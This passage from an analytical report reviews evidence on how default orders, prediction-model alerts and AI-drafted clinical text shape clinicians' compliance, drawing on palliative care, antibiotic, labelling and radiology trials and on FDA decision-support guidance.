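Even a carefully chosen default can be too small for some patients. The Michigan researchers chose 12 doses after asking earlier patients how many they had taken. The median was 6.5, but a quarter had taken about 14 or more. After the change, refills rose by an estimated 23 percentage points relative to the control group, with a margin of error from just below zero to 46. Much of that difference came from a fall in refills among the control patients, so it is weak evidence that the default gave patients too few doses. Satisfaction with pain control didn't change significantly, but patients slept somewhat worse.

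Nine of the Pennsylvania reports described a default value that no longer matched clinical practice. Doctors who keep such a default repeat the same mistake until the hospital corrects the value.

Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* describes one response, which is to leave every medication in an order set unticked. This protects patients from drugs they don't need, but a hurried doctor may forget a drug they do need. Olson and colleagues would tick a test in advance only if almost every patient has it. For such a test, adding it after a doctor forgets it, which can mean drawing blood again, is a bigger burden than occasionally running it unnecessarily. By that standard, the platelet count should have stayed unticked, since doctors removed it from two in five orders.

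## Alerts and orders triggered by prediction models

Hershey Medical Center ticked the platelet count by default for every patient who had a transfusion, whereas a prediction model can limit a default to the patients who seem likely to benefit. Doctors may then also keep the order because they trust the model's estimate for that patient.

Hospitals can deliver the same advice from a prediction model as an alert, which changes care only if the clinician acts on it, or as a default order, which takes effect unless the clinician cancels it.

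### Why alerts look less persuasive than orders

Clinicians override most alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overriding 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. Both figures fall within the range that Raban and colleagues give. By contrast, in a trial by Courtright and colleagues that used no predictive model, clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default palliative care orders.

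Much of this gap comes from what happens when a clinician does nothing. Suppose a doctor receives 100 messages, each proposing a referral for a different patient, and half the patients need one. She has time to read 20, ten of them about patients who need the referral, and judges all 20 correctly.

| | Messages sent as alerts | Messages sent as default orders |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals that go ahead | 10 | 90 |
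| Recorded overrides | 90 | 10 |
| Patients who need a referral but don't get one | 40 | 0 |
| Patients who get a referral they don't need | 0 | 40 |

The doctor reads the same messages, reaches the same conclusions and trusts the model equally in both columns, but the hospital records an override rate of 90% in one and 10% in the other.

Irrelevant alerts also make it harder to compare override rates for alerts and defaults. If only one alert in ten applies to the patient, a doctor who responds correctly to every alert will override 90% of them. False alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. The override rate for one alert therefore depends partly on how many others the hospital sends. Hospitals commonly use alerts for frequent warnings about drug interactions and allergies, whereas the default referrals in trials reach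 clinicians much less often. Anyone comparing published override rates is therefore comparing different messages as well as different ways of delivering them.

Override records rarely show why doctors overrode an alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a Korean emergency department, had no record of doctors' reasons or of what happened to the patients afterwards, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the overrides were appropriate. They suggest using eye trackers to find out whether doctors looked at the alerts.

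A fair test would send the same message about similar patients as either an alert or an order, then measure the care patients received. The hepatitis C trial by Mehta and colleagues came close to this, but it selected patients by simple criteria such as year of birth, so doctors had no individual prediction to trust.

### A default referral for cancer patients

Parikh and colleagues randomized 15 community cancer clinics in Tennessee, seven to a default palliative care referral and eight to usual care. The 562 patients had advanced lung cancer or a cancer of the digestive system other than colorectal cancer.

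An algorithm in the health record chose the patients by adding up points. According to the supplement by Parikh and colleagues, a patient received one point for each of several factors, such as bone metastases, heart failure or being over 70, and two points for each emergency visit or hospital stay in the previous 12 weeks. Patients with stage IV cancer needed one point to qualify, and those with stage III needed two. The researchers adapted the rule from national guidelines, so it was simpler than a model trained on patients' outcomes. Nobody had validated it elsewhere.

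Every Sunday the software scored patients with appointments in the coming week. Research staff then checked each chart and removed patients whose scores were wrong, who were already in hospice care or who had a palliative care visit booked, so doctors received fewer irrelevant messages than the algorithm alone would have produced. This check could matter a great deal, because in *Building a presence*, a study of six health systems, algorithms tended to flag many patients whom staff judged unsuitable after reading the chart.

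In the default clinics, the doctor received an inbox message listing the factors that made the patient eligible. A doctor who disagreed had to reply "Opt-Out" and was supposed to give a reason. If the doctor did not reply, a nurse phoned the patient after 48 hours, explained palliative care and offered a visit.

| Stage in the default clinics | Patients remaining |
|---|---|
| The algorithm selected the patient and staff confirmed it | 296 |
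| The doctor did not opt out | 265 |
| The patient agreed to a visit | 166 |
| The patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 |

That is 44% of patients, compared with 8% under usual care. A few of the 130 may have come through an ordinary referral, which doctors in both groups could still make.

Doctors stopped about one in ten referrals, while patients declined more than one in three. The two groups may have wanted different things, but they also made their choices differently. A referral went ahead unless the doctor objected, whereas patients had to give the nurse an answer when called.

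The patients' scores are weak evidence about whether doctors trusted the algorithm. Doctors who relied on its assessment of need might have canceled more referrals for patients who barely qualified. The average score was 2.9 for the patients they opted out and 3.05 for the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. But there were only 31 opt-outs, and the sample message listed the patient's risk factors without a total score. Doctors who trusted the algorithm completely would also have accepted referrals for low-scoring patients, since they were eligible under its rule.

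The most common reason doctors gave for opting out, cited for 12 patients, was that the patient was too well to need palliative care. One patient had taken the same cancer drug for more than ten years with no sign of active disease. Another was doing well and working part-time. One doctor wrote that the patient qualified "on paper" but currently had no evidence of active disease. These doctors had compared the message with what they knew and rejected it, so at least some opt-outs reflected careful judgement.

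The trial does not show which part of the package made the difference, because the default clinics received the algorithm's selections, the message, the opt-out rule, the request for a reason and the nurse's help together. The clinic network's chief medical officer and president had also signed the message, making their endorsement explicit. The nurse's help may have mattered as much as the default, because under usual care the oncologist had to spot the patient, explain the referral and place it. Peer pressure is a less likely explanation, since doctors in both groups were already receiving reports that compared their referral rates with their colleagues'.

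The visits may have changed treatment near the end of life. Among patients who died during the trial, 6 of 92 in the default clinics received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 under usual care. These numbers are small, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Quality of life did not improve detectably, although only 78 patients completed a follow-up questionnaire at 24 weeks. Late referrals to hospice and overall survival did not differ significantly.

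Other systems act before a clinician makes a decision. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who are getting worse. The alert was associated with more calls to the team and fewer deaths, but other changes in care may have contributed. The rise in calls does not measure clinicians' compliance, because the software made the calls.

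### Predictions without a default

If trust in a prediction is enough to change what doctors do, showing them the prediction should work even when no option is pre-selected. The best evidence that this can work comes from the INSPIRE trials, which Gohil and colleagues (2024) report in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* and a companion paper on urinary tract infection. When a doctor ordered a broad antibiotic for a patient in the first days of a hospital stay, the software estimated the patient's risk of having a resistant infection. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower drug, but the doctor could still order the broad one.

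The trials randomized 59 hospitals. Compared with routine efforts to limit antibiotics, the prompts cut days of broad antibiotic treatment by 28% for pneumonia and 17% for urinary tract infection. Doctors in the prompt hospitals also received education and feedback on their prescribing, so the risk estimates may not account for the whole reduction. Because the prompt combined a prediction with the hospital's explicit advice, a doctor may have switched because she believed the 10% figure or because she didn't want to ignore her employer's recommendation.

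Predictions have done less to increase palliative care referrals. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports a trial of 4,450 patients whom a machine-learning algorithm had identified as being at high risk of death. The trial compared versions of reminders intended to get doctors to discuss patients' goals and record the conversation. Between 7.6% and 8.4% of patients received a palliative care referral within six months, whichever version their clinic used.

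The control group's clinicians also received weekly emails and text messages identifying their high-risk patients, according to the protocol, *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication*. The similar referral rates across groups therefore can't show whether identifying patients helps. But the rate of about 8% shows that doctors can know which patients are at high risk and still seldom refer them, at least when the messages prompt them to do something else. The rate under usual care in Tennessee was also about 8%, though the patients and the periods differed.

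A tool that focused on referral did not raise the overall referral rate either. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* describes software that used patients' symptoms, prognosis and complexity of needs to support referral decisions. Oncologists filled it in at every outpatient visit, but 21% of patients were referred within 24 weeks, compared with 20% before. Some referrals came earlier, particularly for breast and prostate cancer. The study had 190 patients in each period and was not randomized, so it could have missed a modest effect.

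Timing may be one reason for the contrast with INSPIRE. The antibiotic prompt appeared when the doctor was already choosing a drug, and following it meant choosing a different one. To follow a palliative care prompt, a doctor has to start something new, often a difficult conversation, when she may have planned to do something else. A default referral removes much of that work, which could explain its large effect in Tennessee even if oncologists trusted the algorithm no more than they would have trusted an alert.

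Mayo Clinic's software flags hospital patients who may need palliative care and prepares the referral order, but a doctor still has to approve it. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* reports that timely referrals rose by 44% in a randomized trial. Preparing the order saves clicks, but the palliative care team also monitored the model's output and built relationships with the doctors on the wards. Jacob Strand, who chairs the department, said that without that groundwork doctors were sceptical and wanted to know what went into the recommendation. His account suggests that trust matters even when the advice is easy to follow, though it is one clinician's impression in the trade press.

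Some care, such as a conversation about dying, can't be ordered by default the way a consultation can. NCCN's *Well-Timed Nudges Help Care Providers to Honor the Wishes of Patients* (2026) describes a trial at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that used reminders to encourage these conversations among 1,051 patients. The researchers selected patients who were starting a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, without using a prediction model, and limited the reminders to three visits to avoid fatigue. Emailing the clinician and sending the patient a letter and questionnaire raised the odds of a documented conversation by 79%. Neither the email nor the patient materials had a clear effect alone.

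A large trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals tests an active choice for patients at high predicted risk of death. An alert appears at 8 a.m. on a patient's second full day in hospital if the predicted risk of dying within six months is moderate or higher, according to registry details reproduced by Syfrah. BiotechHunter's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* lists the clinician's options as providing palliative care personally, consulting a specialist or deferring.

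The trial has no published results yet. Tundra Space's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* gives an enrolment of 18,884 and a completion date of 17 May 2026, while PAIR Center's *A Pragmatic Clinical Trial To Improve Inpatient Palliative Care Delivery* still lists the trial as in progress. The trial's main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over six months. The prompt could strongly affect what doctors do without changing that number, so the figures on who received palliative care will be a better measure of compliance.

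The original plan included a default, according to a grant abstract copied by AI Analytics. Whenever a clinician declined to provide palliative care herself, the software would enter an order for a specialist. The registry entries don't mention this order. If the researchers dropped it, the trial will show whether asking clinicians for a decision works, but not how much a default would have added.

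### Separating the default from the prediction

None of these trials varied the default and the prediction separately. *Nudging Clinicians to Promote Serious Illness Communication for Critically Ill Patients*, an intensive care trial, separated a prediction from a prompt to act, but the clinicians made the predictions themselves. The researchers asked some clinicians to record how well they expected the patient to be functioning in six months, and others to record whether they had offered comfort-focused treatment and, if not, why. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Penn DBEI reports that neither prompt shortened hospital stays, but that the prompt about comfort-focused treatment was associated with earlier comfort-care orders and more discharges to hospice.

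A trial now under way will isolate the effect of the default much better. PAIR Center's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care (NEEDS-PC)* covers about 18,000 patients at nine MedStar hospitals in and around Washington and Baltimore. Each hospital moves from usual care to an alert that encourages clinicians to order a palliative care consultation, and later to an alert with a default order that they can cancel. According to Tundra Space's *Nudging Effective and Equitable Delivery of Specialty Palliative Care*, both alerts give the same information about the patient's illness and unmet needs. Any difference in their effects should therefore come from the default.

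The first results are due in 2027 or 2028. Because every hospital uses the opt-in alert first, clinicians will have had time to get used to it, or tired of it, before their hospital switches to the default. No group gets the default without the information about needs, so the trial can't show how much that information affects whether clinicians keep the order.

A trial that varied both would need to randomly assign clinics to four groups, each with a different message. The same model would select the patients in every group. The table shows two extreme results, using invented numbers of completed referrals per 100 patients.

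| Message to the doctor | Doctors respond only to the default | Doctors respond only to the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Alert without the risk estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Alert with the risk estimate | 10 | 40 |
| Default referral without the estimate | 40 | 10 |
| Default referral with the estimate | 40 | 40 |

If a trial had only the first and last groups, as the Tennessee trial roughly did, both explanations would predict the same rise from 10 to 40. Their predictions differ only for the two middle groups. A real result would probably be mixed, and the combination might have a larger effect than its parts added together if doctors are more likely to keep a default when they can see a reason for it.

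The messages without an estimate would have to avoid revealing that a model had flagged the patient, since a flag alone implies a high risk. Doctors could also record their own estimate of the patient's need before the message arrives. Otherwise, a doctor who already intended to refer the patient would look like one who trusted the model.

Even this trial would not separate the effect of the effort a default saves from the effect of the endorsement it implies. That would require more groups, such as one in which both answers need a click and one in which doctors know the default is arbitrary.

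Hospitals could learn about the effects of these defaults sooner by comparing patients just above and just below the cutoffs they already use. If a model triggers a default at a predicted risk of 30%, patients at 29.5% and 30.5% have almost the same predicted risk, but only the second group gets the default. A jump in referrals at the cutoff would show the combined effect of the message and the default. It would not separate the effect of the default from that of the news that the patient had crossed the threshold, and it would apply only to patients close to the cutoff. The method also needs a finely graded score, so it wouldn't suit the Tennessee algorithm, which counted whole points.

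### Raising the cost of saying no

Hospitals can also increase compliance with recommendations by making them harder to refuse. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested asking clinicians to justify in writing any antibiotics they prescribed for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. If clinicians wrote nothing, the patient's record showed "No justification given" by default, which few doctors would want their colleagues to see.

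Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the prompt itself accounted for about 7 percentage points of the drop. The prompt gave clinicians no new prediction about the patient, so trust in a model's accuracy can't explain the effect. Having to defend a poor decision in writing may have mattered more than the effort of typing a sentence.

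The Tennessee clinics asked less of doctors, who could choose a reason from a short list. One doctor replied only "no". The effort of typing for a few seconds seems unlikely to explain why 265 referrals stood, although some doctors may have disliked explaining themselves to the network's leaders.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in which a much stronger barrier caused harm. The alert all but blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong, whereas a true hard stop allows no override.

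Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% of similar orders in the control group. Although the alert succeeded in getting doctors to comply, it delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the board overseeing the research ended the trial early. Some of the doctors who complied had presumably been right to want the combination. When an alert is harder to override, a doctor's compliance is weaker evidence that she agrees with it.

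The harm also depends on what the software makes difficult. If an oncologist misses the message in Tennessee, her patient may get an unnecessary phone call and can still decline, but a doctor who can't get past a drug alert may leave her patient untreated.

### Software that offers one recommendation

US regulators have treated the number of options on the screen as a sign of how far software directs a doctor's decision. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it supports or provides recommendations to a professional, and another is that she can review the basis for them so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the first of these to mean that software had to offer a list of options. Frier Levitt explains that critics objected because developers had to invent options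 where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best one.

The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for devices. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, much as the INSPIRE prompts did. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the 6 January version didn't explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

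The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition about independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for one. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the new policy, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the revision also removed a discussion of automation bias from the condition about recommendations.

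That condition distinguishes a single recommendation from a list, but not an option that is already selected from one that isn't. A ranked list of treatments can meet it, as can an order set from which the doctor chooses. Judging by the hepatitis trial, a list with its first item ticked could influence doctors more than a single recommendation they have to order themselves. The FDA might still decide that pre-selection directs the doctor's judgement, which the guidance does not allow. In several of the guidance's examples, a professional is also expected to review, revise and finalise the output, which nobody has to do when an order goes ahead after 48 hours without a response.

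## Experiments with text, labels and findings pre-filled by AI

Unlike the Tennessee referrals, AI-drafted replies, scan reports and visit notes need a professional to send or sign them. But signing takes one click, while correcting a draft means finding the mistake, working out what should replace it and typing the change.

Effort and trust are hard to separate because each affects how much the other matters. Suppose a doctor considers missing a mistake 20 times as bad as the effort of checking a draft. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making only when she thinks more than 5% of drafts contain one. A doctor who thinks 3% do will sign without checking. She would start to check if the effort were halved, which would lower her threshold to 2.5%, or if she learned that 10% of drafts contain mistakes. Evidence that one of these changes reduces compliance therefore doesn't rule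 out that the other would too.

### Wrong labels

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people whom they call clinicians, though 14 were still in medical school. Participants had to mark every medical term in patients' notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. The job is tedious and needs medical knowledge because abbreviations can be ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or a medical student.

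In the second stage of the study, most participants received notes in which software had already marked about three-quarters of the terms and filled in a label for each. They could accept a label with one click, change it or delete it. They accepted more than 99% of the correct labels, and the median participant also accepted 17% of the incorrect ones.

Most people therefore fixed most wrong labels, even though this was slow. Compared with starting from scratch, a correct label saved about two seconds and a wrong one added about five. On these rough figures, pre-filling saves time only if more than about 71% of labels are correct. In the standard version 85% were correct, which works out to an average saving of about one second per label.

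Participants varied widely around the median. One accepted 8% of wrong labels and another accepted 58%. The one who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage, and the one who accepted 8% had been less accurate, so a hospital could not identify people who accept too many wrong labels by testing their skill.

The first stage gives some evidence about trust. Participants marked the terms themselves, and some then saw ten suggested labels and could search the vocabulary for a better one. One group searched 82% of the time when the software had failed to find the right label, but only 73% of the time when the researchers had deleted it from the list. That group correctly marked and labelled 53% of the terms with deleted labels, compared with 76% in the other groups.

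Searching took the same effort in both situations, although the terms were different. The most likely explanation is that participants expected the software to know these terms, so when a label was missing, they assumed the vocabulary didn't contain one.

Warnings about accuracy had less effect. For five participants in the second stage, the software flagged its low-confidence labels. Of these, 70% were correct, compared with 90% of the others. These participants corrected wrong labels no more often than people who saw no flags. This would be evidence against trust as a cause if they had paid attention to the flags, but some said they had paid little.

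### Having to supply the right answer

A more direct test of effort keeps the suggestions the same and changes how much work it takes to disagree. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

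Workers who had to supply the right figure when rejecting a suggestion accepted more wrong figures than workers who only had to reject it, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Over the seven tables that counted, four of which had wrong figures, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. That is about one extra correct answer for every seven people, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work did not make workers less accurate overall, although the abstract stresses the errors they accepted.

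This is roughly what we would expect if changing pre-filled content simply takes effort. The effort stops workers from acting on slight doubts, only some of which are justified, so they accept more errors but also make fewer needless changes. In a hospital, the extra errors may outweigh the avoided changes, because leaving a wrong dose in a discharge letter can do far more harm than rewording a correct sentence.

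Effort may not be the whole explanation. A worker who must type the right figure has to look for it, and she may then find that the AI was right, which would also reduce needless changes. The rise in accepted errors fits the effort explanation better, though some workers may have looked for a better figure, found none and concluded that the AI's was correct.

Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, and this made no meaningful difference. That is weak evidence that people did not accept wrong figures mainly to avoid effort, because the bonus was small and most workers could expect not to win it.

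The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. Workers who started with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards. Beck and colleagues suggest that people judged each table afresh or already had firm views about AI. Many workers may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust.

General attitudes to AI did predict performance. Among the approximately 1,200 workers who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views let more errors through. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the difference may reflect something else about these people, but it persisted after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

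Beck and colleagues recommend having one group mark the errors and another fix them if the extra work discourages corrections. The people marking errors would then no longer have that reason to let a doubtful figure stand. In a clinic, a second person would also have to learn about the patient.

Crowd workers have no patients or professional reputation to protect. There is less evidence from professionals outside medicine. Levy and colleagues cite a study by Green and others in which translators noticed that they adopted the machine's phrasing even when it didn't match their usual style. But a sentence often has several good translations, so keeping the machine's version is not necessarily a mistake.

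### What a draft leaves out

A draft visit note can contain an error, such as a wrong dose, or leave out something the patient mentioned. A doctor who checks each statement in the note against her memory can find the errors but will miss the omissions. To find those, she has to go back over the visit and check whether each point appears in the note, which is much of the work of writing it herself.

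Levy and colleagues measured this with the terms that their software had not marked. The median participant who received pre-filled labels found 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for participants who started from unmarked notes. The second group had only three people, so comparing each person's two stages is more convincing. On terms of this kind, participants who received pre-filled labels did 12% worse on average than in the first stage, while the others improved by 4%.

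Adding a term took the same clicks whether or not the software had marked others, so the effort of making a change can't explain the drop. Participants may have taken the marked terms as a sign that the software had found everything important. One, who found 56% of the unmarked terms, down from 71%, wrote that the marked sections were "fairly comprehensive". Others may have read less closely once most of the page looked finished. None of them seems to have noticed the drop, and all said afterwards that the pre-filled labels had made it easier to find the remaining terms.

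The table shows how often people missed each kind of fault in the two experiments. Rows can be compared within each experiment but not between the two, because the tasks were too different.

| Study | Fault in the pre-filled work | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Figure with a mistyped digit | 18% |
| | Figure from the wrong year or category | About 23% |
| | Figure that broke the rules for what to count | 69% |
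| Levy and colleagues | Wrong label on a medical term | 17% |
| | Marked words that should have been left unmarked | 33% |
| | Medical term left unmarked | 42% (26% without pre-filled labels) |

Workers had to understand the accounting rules to catch those errors, so the 69% probably has little to do with effort or trust. Someone who doesn't know that a figure is wrong will accept it however easy it is to reject. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we don't know how many of these answers the workers would have got wrong anyway. The share of errors let through is therefore an upper limit on the share that workers accepted because the answer was pre-filled.

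AI reports on chest X-rays seem to leave findings out more often than they invent them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, summarises a large study in which readers rated reports written entirely by AI. In 18.5% of ratings the report had missed a finding, and in 11.3% it included one that wasn't there, though the count the review gives for the second figure doesn't match the percentage. Radiologists' reports were only slightly better, at 17.8% and 9.7%.

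A draft that misses about as much as a radiologist can still be useful if the two miss different things. If their misses were unrelated, a radiologist who read every film fully and then compared her findings with the draft would overlook a finding in only about 3% of reports (the draft's miss rate of 18.5% multiplied by the radiologist's 17.8%), compared with 18.5% if she signed the draft without looking. The true figure for careful readers is probably well above 3%, since faint shadows are hard to detect for both. The benefit still depends on her reading the film as closely as she would without a draft, and Levy's participants fell slightly short of this with their notes.

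Researchers can also easily miss omissions when they assess drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice tools that draft clinical notes, reports that AI-written notes score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. It also warns that these fluent notes can contain inventions or omissions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Reviewers can judge a note's organisation by reading it, but they need a record of the visit to see what is missing.

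### Drafts in everyday use

Clinicians do not send most of the replies that AI drafts for them, so one-click acceptance is not enough to make people comply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Clinicians who already know what to say may find it quicker to write a short reply than to read a longer draft.

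Staff use of the AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the instructions it gave the AI. This suggests that the quality of a draft matters as well as its presence on the screen, although the study was observational and had no randomized comparison group. A better draft is also both more believable and less work to edit, so the study can't show whether staff used more drafts because they trusted them more or because editing them took less effort.

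*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern across 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work. The drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves, which gave clinicians more to read when checking them.

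Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. As the title indicates, a faulty draft can take up time that the tool is supposed to save. Wrong labels did the same in Levy's experiment.

Frequent editing doesn't show that clinicians catch the mistakes. A doctor can soften and shorten a reply but leave in wrong advice about a drug. To count the errors that clinicians miss, researchers need to know exactly what is wrong in each message, but records of everyday use show only how much of the wording changed.

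Radiologists have more reason to use a draft, since every scan needs a report. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital trial in which two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray. One revised an AI draft as needed, the other wrote a report independently, and a senior radiologist finalised the result. Reports based on drafts scored an average of 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. They also varied less in quality, which could mean that the drafts helped most where the radiologist would otherwise have written a poor report.

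These scores measure the finished reports, so they combine the help from good drafts with the harm from bad ones. The average score could rise even if radiologists signed off on every mistake the AI made, as long as it made fewer than they would have made without it.

Studies of speed have the same limitation. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* examined 11,980 X-rays read with an AI draft in live practice and found that radiologists documented their findings more efficiently when they used the drafts. The study was observational, so part of the difference may have come from which X-rays had a draft. Radiologists also become more efficient if they check less, not just if they type less, and checking less is not clearly an improvement.

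In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who could copy and edit an AI-written report took an average of 13.13 minutes to interpret a CT scan and report on it, compared with 26.25 minutes without AI. They said they had reviewed each scan carefully first and had not missed anything the AI found. If so, most of the time saved was in writing, and the draft had little chance to influence what they saw. But these are the radiologists' own impressions, and Levy's participants were just as confident that they had been thorough. *NV-Reason-CT* also did not test whether the radiologists' reports were accurate.

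Researchers know even less about ambient documentation tools, which listen to a visit and draft the note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that most evaluations have relied on reports from clinicians and patients about ease of use, trust and time, while few have compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluent prose makes people less critical, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

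### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Professionals can record their own view before seeing a draft, to keep it from shaping their judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, which they could change after seeing the AI's results. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience.

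The AI displayed a confidence score for each finding and flagged those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's results first reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.07, one-sided test).

Comparing findings just above and just below the cutoff gives clearer evidence. Radiologists could eventually see the score for both groups, so the triangle added hardly any information about the dog. The table shows how often radiologists reported these findings.

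| AI's confidence | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

Reporting jumped by 28 percentage points at the cutoff in the first group and by 15 in the second. The second group gave nearly all its final answers before seeing any triangles, so its jump probably means that the findings just above the cutoff were easier to see. The 13-point difference between the groups is a rough estimate of the triangle's effect on people who saw it before judging.

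Saved effort can't explain those 13 points. Every answer on the form started at "no", so radiologists had to click to agree with a triangle but not to ignore it. Trust in the AI's accuracy is also a poor explanation, because the score was almost the same on both sides of the cutoff. The triangle may have drawn radiologists' attention to findings they would otherwise have passed over, or they may have read it as the software's recommendation.

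When radiologists judge an image before seeing the AI's answer, their own answer becomes the starting point and still influences them. They changed only 5% of their provisional answers that differed from the AI's. They may have had good reason to keep their answers, since only 52% of the AI's flags matched the majority view of the experts who originally read the images. But they were also reluctant to use the AI when it was right. Their accuracy for findings on which experts usually agree was as follows.

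| | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
| AI incorrect | 62% | 66% |

If these small differences are real, judging first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The case for judging first is stronger when the AI's errors do much more harm than its correct answers do good. But the order made almost no difference for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of those flags when they saw the AI's results first and 65% when they judged first, perhaps because they looked hard for dangerous conditions either way.

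The remedy took no measurable extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But with so few radiologists, the true difference could have been more than a minute in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a slowdown that would matter in a busy clinic. Fogliato and colleagues also review experiments, mostly with lay participants, in which people who had to stop and think before seeing AI advice relied on it less but took longer.

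Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output probably adds more time when the output is drafted text than when it is a list of yes-or-no findings. A radiologist who writes a complete report before opening the AI's draft saves no time by having the draft. She could instead list her main findings, then open the draft and check that each one appears. If making the list added three minutes to a CT report like those in the 2026 study, she would still save about ten of the thirteen minutes. The list would also give her something to compare the draft with, which readers need to notice omissions.

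Levy and colleagues suggest other ways to keep people checking. The software could mark a term without filling in its label, so that users have to decide on one, or it could insert a few deliberate errors and tell users when they have accepted one. Planting errors would also give a hospital a running count of the errors its staff let through. In live patient records, the hospital would need a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it.

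## Natural experiments with recommendations to judges and detention officers

Kentucky's bail reform added a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had, so any change in their decisions is unlikely to be due to trust in the algorithm's accuracy. A 2017 change to US immigration software is harder to interpret because the software's predictions changed along with its recommendations.

These recommendations are not strictly defaults, because a judge setting bail can't comply by doing nothing and has to announce a decision whether or not she follows the recommendation.

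### Adding advice to a score judges already had

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge, usually within 24 hours. The judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must pay bail to leave jail. McKay describes one man, arrested in 2018, who couldn't pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

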